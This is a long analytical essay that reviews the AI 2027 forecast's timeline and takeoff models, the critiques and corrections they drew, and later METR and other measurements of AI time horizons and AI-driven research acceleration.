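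Listing the gaps has an advantage over extending one trend line, because it makes the forecast easier to argue with. But the evidence for most of the gaps is thin. For the feedback gap, Lifland guessed that taking away repeated scored attempts would add 1 to 18 months. He multiplied that by 2 to 10 because real work is even vaguer, and then by 10% to 50% because an AI capable of month-long projects would already have learned most of what it needed. Jurkovic looked at METR's messier tasks, where AI success was 7 to 15 months behind its success on the tidy ones. FutureSearch noted that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times, and concluded that the agents depended heavily on having a score. All three approaches are reasonable, but their estimates differ by a factor of six.

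### titotal's critique

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, published a critique of the forecast after going through its code. According to titotal, the models were badly built, regardless of whether their inputs were too optimistic.

The formula above implies that, on the superexponential curve, the date hardly depends on how capable AI is today. This is grounds for complaint, because a forecast that starts from a measurement should depend more on its value. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely time for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035. The change adds about 36 doublings. At 4.5 months each, they would delay an exponential forecast by more than 13 years, but on the superexponential curve they delay Jurkovic's threshold by only about 15 months.

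Lifland answered that the probability of superexponential growth should depend on the starting horizon. The argument for such growth concerns month-long projects, so nobody who thought AI could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work would give it a 45% probability. His reply is fair for the 15-nanosecond case, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet could manage 15 minutes, which is also far short of a month, and the original model let the growth curve begin to steepen immediately.

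The 10% reduction per doubling was another weak point. The simulation drew most of its inputs from a range but held this one fixed, and the forecast gave no reason for choosing 10%. Reaching Lifland's ten-year threshold takes 51 months with a 5% reduction but only 28 with a 15% reduction.

titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it would have described the past. The research speed-up formula implied that AI progress had become about two-thirds faster since 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. With the speed-ups included, the median superexponential curve missed METR's earlier results badly and the exponential one fitted them only loosely. Choosing parameters to fit the data better didn't solve the problem. titotal fitted two different curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and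 could hardly tell them apart. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a few months. METR had looked at the same points and decided that they couldn't support anything more elaborate than an exponential.

In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, the RE-Bench curve did not feed into the simulation. The code used date ranges that the forecasters had typed in: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. titotal at first accused the forecasters of leaving these ranges out of their write-up, then corrected this because a table included them. titotal still objected that a reader would naturally assume the fitted curve produced the dates. titotal also objected to the assumed ceiling of 2, because a curve fitted without it suggested that scores had already nearly peaked. Lifland had the stronger argument about the ceiling, since the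 unconstrained fit put the peak at about 0.5 and the benchmark's own reference solutions score 1.

The most embarrassing finding was that no version of the model had produced the steep curve of time horizons that AI 2027 uses to illustrate its forecast. Alexander and Kokotajlo had both shared versions of the graph online with new AI results added. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the models used 10%. The graph left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose results made the fit look worse, and it put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes when METR had measured 15. Whenever a new model landed near the curve, readers could mistake the result for support for the forecast.

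### What the authors conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 under their bounty scheme. They apologised for the graph, which Lifland found unrepresentative after comparing it with actual simulation runs. They dropped one argument for superexponential growth, that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, because this trend, if it was evidence at all, was evidence against such growth. They also agreed that the model might be better without RE-Bench, and that they should have explained how the forecasters adjusted its saturation dates by hand.

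They did not concede that a superhuman coder by 2027 was implausible. They first said the critique wouldn't significantly change their overall median, but later amended this to say it plausibly would. Lifland continued to defend superexponential growth, arguing that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks must be easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. He estimated that even without superexponential growth, the model gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

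By then Lifland had already revised both models, in response to suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The revision is dated May 2025, though it went online in June:

| Lifland's median for a superhuman coder | April 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | August 2027 | February 2029 |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 | March 2030 |

Most of the delay came from a better treatment of diminishing returns in research, which added 13 months to the time-horizon model's forecast and 8 to the other model's. Allowing the 10% figure to vary added only a month to each. Superexponential growth could now begin at some later horizon instead of at the start. titotal calculated that, with this change, the chance of such growth eventually beginning rose to about 90%, and found the new assumption harder to justify than the old one.

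Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed another error in December 2025. Their formula for the research speed-up was supposed to interpolate only the extra progress that AI contributed, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier. Lifland's multiplier rose from 1.1 to 8.5, and its halfway value came out as 3.06 instead of 1.87. The bug made the median about nine months too early, which is longer than the five months between the story's superhuman coder and its superhuman researcher.

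Lifland's broader defence was that the model, despite its faults, was the least bad one available. He argued that it let people see where the estimates came from and gave other forecasters something to improve, whereas the alternative was for everyone to just state a year. He has a point, since titotal could find the errors only because the authors had published the code. Lifland also said the modelling was a significant part of the reason Kokotajlo moved his own median to 2028.

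One commenter replied that being the best forecast in the field doesn't make a forecast good. If small changes in the inputs greatly change the answer, and the authors choose inputs that feel right, the commenter argued, they might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland admitted that he had probably tuned the parameters somewhat to his existing beliefs, though he had tried not to. His defence justifies publishing the model but gives readers little reason to trust the dates.

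### What later measurements showed

For a while after publication, AI progress seemed to be falling behind the forecast. In August 2025, a user of the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Another user replied that AI 2027's graph showed four hours at 80% by the end of the year, and called the result strong evidence against the superexponential model. But the model hadn't produced that graph. With the authors' central inputs and no research speed-up, the exponential and superexponential curves both give an 80% horizon of about 32 minutes for August 2025 and about an hour for December. GPT-5's result was slightly below both curves and couldn't distinguish between them.

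Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. He had thought there was a real possibility that 50% horizons would reach eight hours by that summer, and he concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than before.

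The estimates then rose. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks to its test suite and removed flawed ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes, according to a mirror of Wikipedia's table of METR results. METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, and an April summary puts the model's horizon at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher explained that within weeks of publishing her 2026 forecasts on 14 January, she found her software predictions "much too conservative".

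Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was 1 hour 3 minutes, about a fourteenth of its 50% horizon before the correction. In METR's original study, the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon doubled about every six months in the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, though this comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks during that time. The timeline models use the 80% horizon, so the record 50% results made the forecast look more accurate than it was.

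*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed a slower doubling time of 4.5 months. In March 2025, the evidence for the faster recent rate came from a handful of models and the rate could easily have been a blip, but their decision to give it so much weight turned out well.

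The evidence supports superexponential growth less well. If every doubling took 10% less time than the last, the doubling time should have fallen from 4.5 months to about 2.5 by November 2026, even without any help from AI in research. Instead, estimates of the doubling time since 2024 have gone from 3.5 months to about 3 and back to 3.6. This looks more like a switch to a faster exponential around 2024 than a growth rate that keeps rising, although estimates that vary this much could hide a gentle acceleration.

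Fithian (2026) found another reason for caution in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through this range in 2024 and early 2025, which may explain part of the apparent acceleration at the time. Outside this range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It does not level off among the longest tasks, as it should if longer doublings were getting easier, which the superexponential argument requires.

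### Measurements at the edge of their range

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks in METR's original calculation took people eight hours or less. An AI that passes nearly all of them has a long horizon, but the tests can't measure how long. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR gets these intervals by refitting the curve to many random resamples of its tasks, and each fit depends heavily on which of the few very hard tasks the resample includes.

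METR acknowledged the problem in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that measuring these abilities is becoming harder. METR had added much longer tasks but had to estimate how long they would take people, so the top of the chart now also depends partly on judgement.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the uncertainty in human times matters. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would shift an exponential forecast by one or two doublings, or about five months. The trend could still be biased if METR used stronger people on its harder tasks, because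 those tasks would then look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

These tasks may also not represent the job. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Lifland expected the gap between the tasks and the job to take six months to close, and Jurkovic expected three. The result doesn't quite refute them, since designing an evaluation takes the kind of research judgement that the definition of a superhuman coder leaves out. But FutureSearch's estimate of 18 months looks more accurate.

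Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about AI use inside the companies. At 80% success, AI 2027's horizons were 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's. Those ratios combine two errors, a trend line that ran too high and a test that is easier than real work. Naam also estimated what the same models would score on METR's tasks, and got 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are closer to the gap between test and workplace. Lifland had in effect allowed for a 20-fold gap when he raised his requirement from six months to ten years, and Jurkovic had allowed for much less. Naam's estimates are approximate because he converted them from scores on a general index of AI ability, but they support the higher threshold.

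### A simpler model

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR researcher Thomas Kwa presented a model that avoids time horizons. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the model that replaced AI 2027's originals in December 2025. He reported that changing one parameter, which governs superexponential growth, could move the 33-parameter model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. He thinks nobody can define time horizons well enough to settle that parameter.

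In Kwa's model, *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. As computing power and software improve, *f* rises along an S-shaped curve towards 1 but never reaches it. People concentrate on the remaining tasks, which multiplies their effective labour by 1/(1 − *f*), or by 2 when half the tasks are automated and by 100 when 99% are. Research output rises far less, because it also depends on computing power. If labour has an exponent of 0.2, which is within the range Kwa considers, a hundred times the labour multiplies output by only about 2.5.

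Kwa assumed no superexponential growth in ability and no complete automation, yet his median date for 99% automation of AI research was 2032. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or someone deliberately slowed it. Automating AI research is a broader milestone than a superhuman coder, so 2032 is not directly comparable with March 2027. But his forecast does show that a forecaster can leave out the most disputed part of AI 2027's model and still expect drastic change within a decade.

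Kwa's smaller model makes guesses easier to spot, but its inputs are also largely guesswork. He called them "basically educated guesses", spent about 15 hours on the project, and put little weight on the exact year. He also couldn't test the model on the past, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

### Measured inputs and guessed inputs

The effect of each input in AI 2027's time-horizon model is easiest to see by changing one at a time. The changes below start from Jurkovic's exponential case, in which AI needs 45 months to reach his threshold:

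| Input | Where it came from | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon, 15 minutes | METR's measurement | At 30 minutes, 4.5 months earlier |
| Doubling time, 4.5 months | A judgement between measured rates of 2.5 to 7 months | At 7 months, 25 months later |
| Required horizon, 1.5 months | Judgement | At Lifland's 10 years, 28 months later |
| Exponential growth | Judgement, with weak evidence | If superexponential, 16 months earlier |
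| Speed-up from AI help | Judgement | If included, with the bug corrected, about 15 months earlier |

METR measured only one input directly, and it has the smallest effect on the forecast date. The doubling time was partly measured, and it has held up well. The shift from the end of 2028 to 2027 comes entirely from the authors' judgement about how growth would steepen and how much AI would help.

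Later data have not settled the largest disagreement, because nobody has shown how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from a working week in November 2026, they will pass Jurkovic's threshold around September 2027 and Lifland's around July 2029. Those dates are for a 50% success rate, and at the 80% both forecasters required, they would be roughly 8 to 14 months later.

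## The forecast year from superhuman coder to superintelligence

A superhuman coder would automate only part of AI research, because someone would still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results. In AI 2027's race ending, AI takes over that work too and becomes superintelligent nine months after the superhuman coder appears. Kokotajlo and Lifland built a separate takeoff model to support this pace. It is based on even less data than the timeline models, because nobody can measure how a superhuman coder affects research before one exists.

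### Human years and calendar months

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help, with the same number of researchers and the same chips throughout. They then estimated how much AI would speed up research at each milestone (the progress multiplier), which shortens years of human work to months.

| Gap | Human-only time | 80% range | Multiplier, start to end | Calendar time |
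|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 1.5 to 10 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

The calendar times come from a short calculation that lets the multiplier rise as the AI improves. Suppose it grows exponentially from *a* to *b* over a gap of *G* human-years. Once *x* of those years are done, the multiplier is

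*m*(*x*) = *a* × (*b*/*a*)^(*x*/*G*)

A small piece of work d*x* takes d*x*/*m*(*x*) of calendar time, and adding up all the pieces gives

time = *G* / ln(*b*/*a*) × (1/*a* − 1/*b*)

Crossing the gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher takes 4/1.61 × (0.20 − 0.04), or 0.40 years. Crossing all the gaps takes a little over ten months, for research that would take humans 118 years.

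This simplifies the forecast's simulation, which draws the human-only times at random from their ranges. Its median is about 13 months, because a long draw can add decades while a short one subtracts only a few months. In at least a tenth of the runs, superintelligence doesn't arrive until after 2100.

The result depends heavily on the multipliers:

| Assumption | Time from superhuman coder to superintelligence |
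|---|---|
| Central estimates | 10 months |
| Every multiplier halved | 21 months |
| Multiplier stops rising at 25 | 5 years |
| Multipliers of 2, 5, 10 and 20 | 11 years |
| Multiplier stays at 5 | Over 23 years |

The last 95 years of human-only work before superintelligence make up four-fifths of the total work but less than a fifth of the calendar time. Most of the work therefore happens at multipliers above 250, about which the authors knew least. Their simulation doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because it varies the human-only times but holds every multiplier fixed. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute this limitation to lack of time.

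### Where the numbers came from

The four-year estimate comes from imagining what a superhuman coder might lack. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that it would already be a superhuman researcher, and a 25% chance that it would need new training at a similar cost, which they guessed would take people about two years. They gave a 30% chance that it would need much more expensive training and a 30% chance that it would need a scientific advance, and guessed that either would take about five years. They reasoned that AI researchers had overcome many comparable barriers in the previous decade.

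The 19 years come from a formula for diminishing returns. AI 2027 assumes that by the time AI matches a company's median researcher, the field will have done about 10 years' worth of research at its 2025 pace. People would need another 5 years to make AI match the best researcher, multiplying the total by 1.5. By definition, a superintelligent researcher is twice as far above the best human as the best is above the median, so the total must grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more. That takes it from 15 years to about 34, an increase of 19. If matching the best researcher took 10 years instead of 5, the same formula would give 60.

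AI 2027 offers a guess of about one and a half more jumps of this size to reach superintelligence, with a range from 0.3 to 7.5. Each jump multiplies the total by 2.25, so 7.5 of them would require nearly 15,000 years of work even with central estimates for everything else. The million-year figure comes from draws with many slow jumps.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multiplier of 5 by breaking research into parts. They assumed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but that researchers would still have to wait for experiments. They listed ways faster coding could save computing power. A company could give all its chips to the most urgent project for a while (1.5 to 3 times faster), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs before they waste a run (1.2 to 2) and test more in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5). They took off up to 20% because identical copies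 of an AI share blind spots. Multiplying these guesses gave 5.8, and they settled on 5.

The same method gave 417 for a superhuman researcher. AI 2027 treats this as too high and gives more weight to two other methods, which gave 26 and 24. Rejecting 417 was sensible, but it also casts doubt on the 5, as AI 2027 acknowledges.

To get 26, AI 2027 starts with a poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work at 60% of their normal speed with a tenth of the computing power. It lowers this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, and to 22% with a thirtieth of the computing power. (The formula actually gives 26%, which makes little difference.) People thinking thirty times faster would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought, so they would make progress about seven times as fast. AI 2027 then multiplies by 3 for having thirty times as many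 workers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best, and reduces the result for lack of diversity.

The figure of 24 started with interviews of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They imagined having 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 1.5 to 20 and averaged about 5. AI 2027 doubled that average to convert overall progress into algorithmic progress, then multiplied by 2.5 because the AIs would match the best researchers.

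Both methods use the same factor of 2.5, so the close agreement between 24 and 26 is less impressive than it looks. That factor came from eight of the authors' friends who work or have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed entirely by median researchers. For **research taste** alone, AI researchers' term for skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, the figure was 3.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland squared this to get roughly 10, which raised the multiplier from 25 to 250. They guessed another factor of 8 to reach 2,000.

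So the highest multipliers extend a comparison between human colleagues to minds far beyond any human. The argument for this is that research talent seems to have a long tail, with no sign of levelling off among the best people. That makes it plausible that AI could have much better taste than the best human, but it doesn't show how much faster research would then go. FutureSearch expected the first two gaps to take about 0.55 years and one year, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gave 0.3 years for each.

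### Experiments need chips

A common objection to large multipliers is **Amdahl's law**, a rule from computer engineering. If some task takes up 10% of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, research can become at most ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can also choose better experiments. If researchers learn three times as much from each experiment, progress triples even if experiments take as long as before. This is a good answer to the strict form of the law, but it makes the forecast depend even more on research taste.

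The computing power needed for experiments is a more serious constraint. A thousand AI researchers can't all test their ideas at once on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, from how companies' mix of staff and chips changes when the relative price changes. If σ is above 1, more labour can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the supply of chips limits research however many AI researchers a company runs.

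Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. On this measure σ is 2.58, and a software-driven explosion looks possible. But the largest models also grew, so each experiment near the frontier became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

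Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu lacked data on research computing, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They admit that this amounts to assuming the number of frontier experiments never changed.

The pace of this forecast year depends heavily on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that they often may not, because it attributes much of the gain in efficiency to methods whose benefits grow with scale and can look modest in small tests. If that is right, a shortage of chips would slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as the training of bigger models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and treats computing power for experiments as the only input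 to algorithmic progress. The paper acknowledges that this rules out a software-only explosion by assumption.

On the other side, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and that better extrapolation methods may be possible. They call the evidence on computing power mixed and say only more data can settle the question. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

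Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for the chip shortage in their model, so coding 100 times faster makes research only five times faster. They also point to the very high pay of top researchers as a sign that talent matters even when chips are scarce. But they estimated how much the shortage would slow superhuman researchers largely from the poll of six people, most of whom probably used less computing power than a frontier team.

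Training takes time as well as chips. Chan and colleagues report that a large training run can last three months or more, but the whole step from superintelligent researcher to superintelligence takes about two months in the takeoff model, which is hardly enough to train one new model from scratch. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a company would mostly keep improving the same model instead. Companies already make large improvements after the initial training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

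### Ideas get harder to find

Even with enough chips, the easiest improvements come first. Economists who study AI takeoff measure the returns to research effort with one number, **r**. Each time the total research done to date doubles, AI software becomes 2^r times as productive.

Suppose AI does all the research, so that more productive software means proportionally more research per month. If r is 1.2, doubling the total research done makes the AI workforce 2.3 times as productive. The next doubling requires twice as much work but takes only 2/2.3, or 87%, as long, so progress keeps speeding up. If r is 0.8, the workforce becomes only 1.74 times as productive, the next doubling takes 15% longer, and progress slows down.

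Kokotajlo and Lifland's central guesses imply an r of about 4, at which each doubling would take an eighth as long as the one before. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sets a new estimate beside earlier ones by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill:

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
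|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Guesses about the gap between median and best researchers | 4 | not given |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the computing power needed to reach a fixed test score | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
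| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the measured values are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include values below it, and none reaches 4. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that such measurements mostly track how much less computing power a new algorithm needs to match an old result, and leave out that the best algorithms also achieve things old ones couldn't with any amount of computing power. They say Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best chess engines. Davidson, of the research group Forethought, had doubled r in his own work to allow for this. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought doubling wasn't enough, but had no measurement of how large the increase should be.

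Even if r were only slightly above 1, AI progress could speed up greatly. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. In AI 2027, the multiplier rises tenfold, from 25 to 250, in under four months. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Davidson gave a 50% chance that full automation would produce three years of normal progress in one.

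Tadepalli objects to treating research as a single quantity of labour, which would imply that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, a self-sustaining explosion requires AI to take over new research tasks fast enough that the remaining human work doesn't limit progress. The compute needed to run AI must also fall fast enough that a fixed stock of chips doesn't provide less and less labour for each task. Each rate has a threshold of 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the likelier obstacle.

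Both requirements hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as a probability, because the historical data are too noisy to support one. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so it can't be used to answer the objection that chips will run short.

By the end of 2025, eight months after publishing the scenario, the AI 2027 team had become less confident of a fast takeoff. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes experimental computing power, and in it better research taste alone is usually not enough for an intelligence explosion. With median inputs, each doubling of the speed-up takes 20% longer than the last, whereas in the AI 2027 model it took about 30% less time. The new model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the old model's median. After adjusting for what the new model left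 out, Lifland, one of the scenario's main authors, put the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year at 30%.

### Learning to choose experiments

The takeoff model also assumes that AI will acquire research taste soon after mastering coding. Checking whether a line of research was worth pursuing takes longer than having a computer check code, and Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that "it seems really hard to get ground truth for such tasks".

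They suggest some substitutes. An AI could practise predicting an experiment's result before running it, or try to pick out the most promising discoveries of the past six months without any knowledge of that period. They also point out that much of a superhuman coder's work is hard to check automatically, such as writing code that faithfully carries out a scientist's intentions. Whatever method solves that problem might also work for research taste. This is plausible, but it is also why they gave a 30% chance that closing the gap would require a new scientific idea, which they thought would take people 2 to 15 years.

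Later evidence is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI was better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed, at least in some situations. They also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Many AI experiments run entirely on computers and give clear scores, so an AI can learn from its own attempts far faster in AI research than in biology.

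### Whether AI speeds up its makers

All these arguments concern AI more capable than any yet built. Researchers can measure the speed-up from existing AI, though doing so has proved surprisingly difficult.

In the best early experiment, run between February and June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster.

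A second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, suggested that AI speeds developers up (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the original trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers in 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR doesn't trust these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore missed much of the work where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger.

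AI companies' own staff report much bigger gains. A LessWrong thread by wunan discusses an Anthropic survey in which the heaviest users of AI reported a median gain of 2x and a mean above 3x. One contributor noted that these figures, taken at face value, would put progress ahead of even AI 2027. Others didn't believe the figures, citing the developers in METR's first trial who had misjudged their own speed. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

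Counting AI's work avoids that problem but doesn't measure how much faster the models improve. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic as saying that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI is doing much more of the work, but because code now takes less effort to produce, the code may include a lot that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

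### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

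METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The published evidence relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

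With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The gap is a good reason not to treat Anthropic's figure as typical of the industry.

The scores of unreleased models strengthen the case that progress is accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and then returned to its old rate. Mowshowitz also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, whose analysis of time horizons had been cautious in 2025, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

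METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. The 80% estimate is therefore less certain than the doubling.

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could say which kinds of evidence were missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, but readers can't check its central judgement. METR took no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

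Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

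The doubling applies to the kind of work AI does best. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

### From 1.7 to 2,000

AI 2027's multiplier includes only the speed-up from AI, so METR's figure of 2 is too high for a direct comparison. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert it to 1.7. The arithmetic is roughly that if AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 2, other factors alone would have raised the pace to 1.2, and 2/1.2 is about 1.7. The same calculation for the ends of METR's range gives about 1.2 and 2.1.

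This greatly surprised the forecasters. Even in their most aggressive model, with Kokotajlo's inputs from August, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 was less than 4%. They brought their timelines forward as a result.

They also stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power. If progress rose with the square root of labour, for example, employees would have to become 2.9 times as productive. AI 2027's multipliers apply only to the algorithmic half of progress, so an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires a multiplier of 2.4.

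Lifland and colleagues count a multiplier of 1.7 as five months ahead of the scenario. By this rougher conversion it looks closer to on schedule, since the scenario's multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027. Either way, METR's result is evidence against the strongest version of the mechanism objection, that AI would hardly speed up AI research at all. Anthropic already seems to be well inside the range that Inference's reviewer expected from superhuman coders (20% to three times faster), even though METR reports that Anthropic's AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

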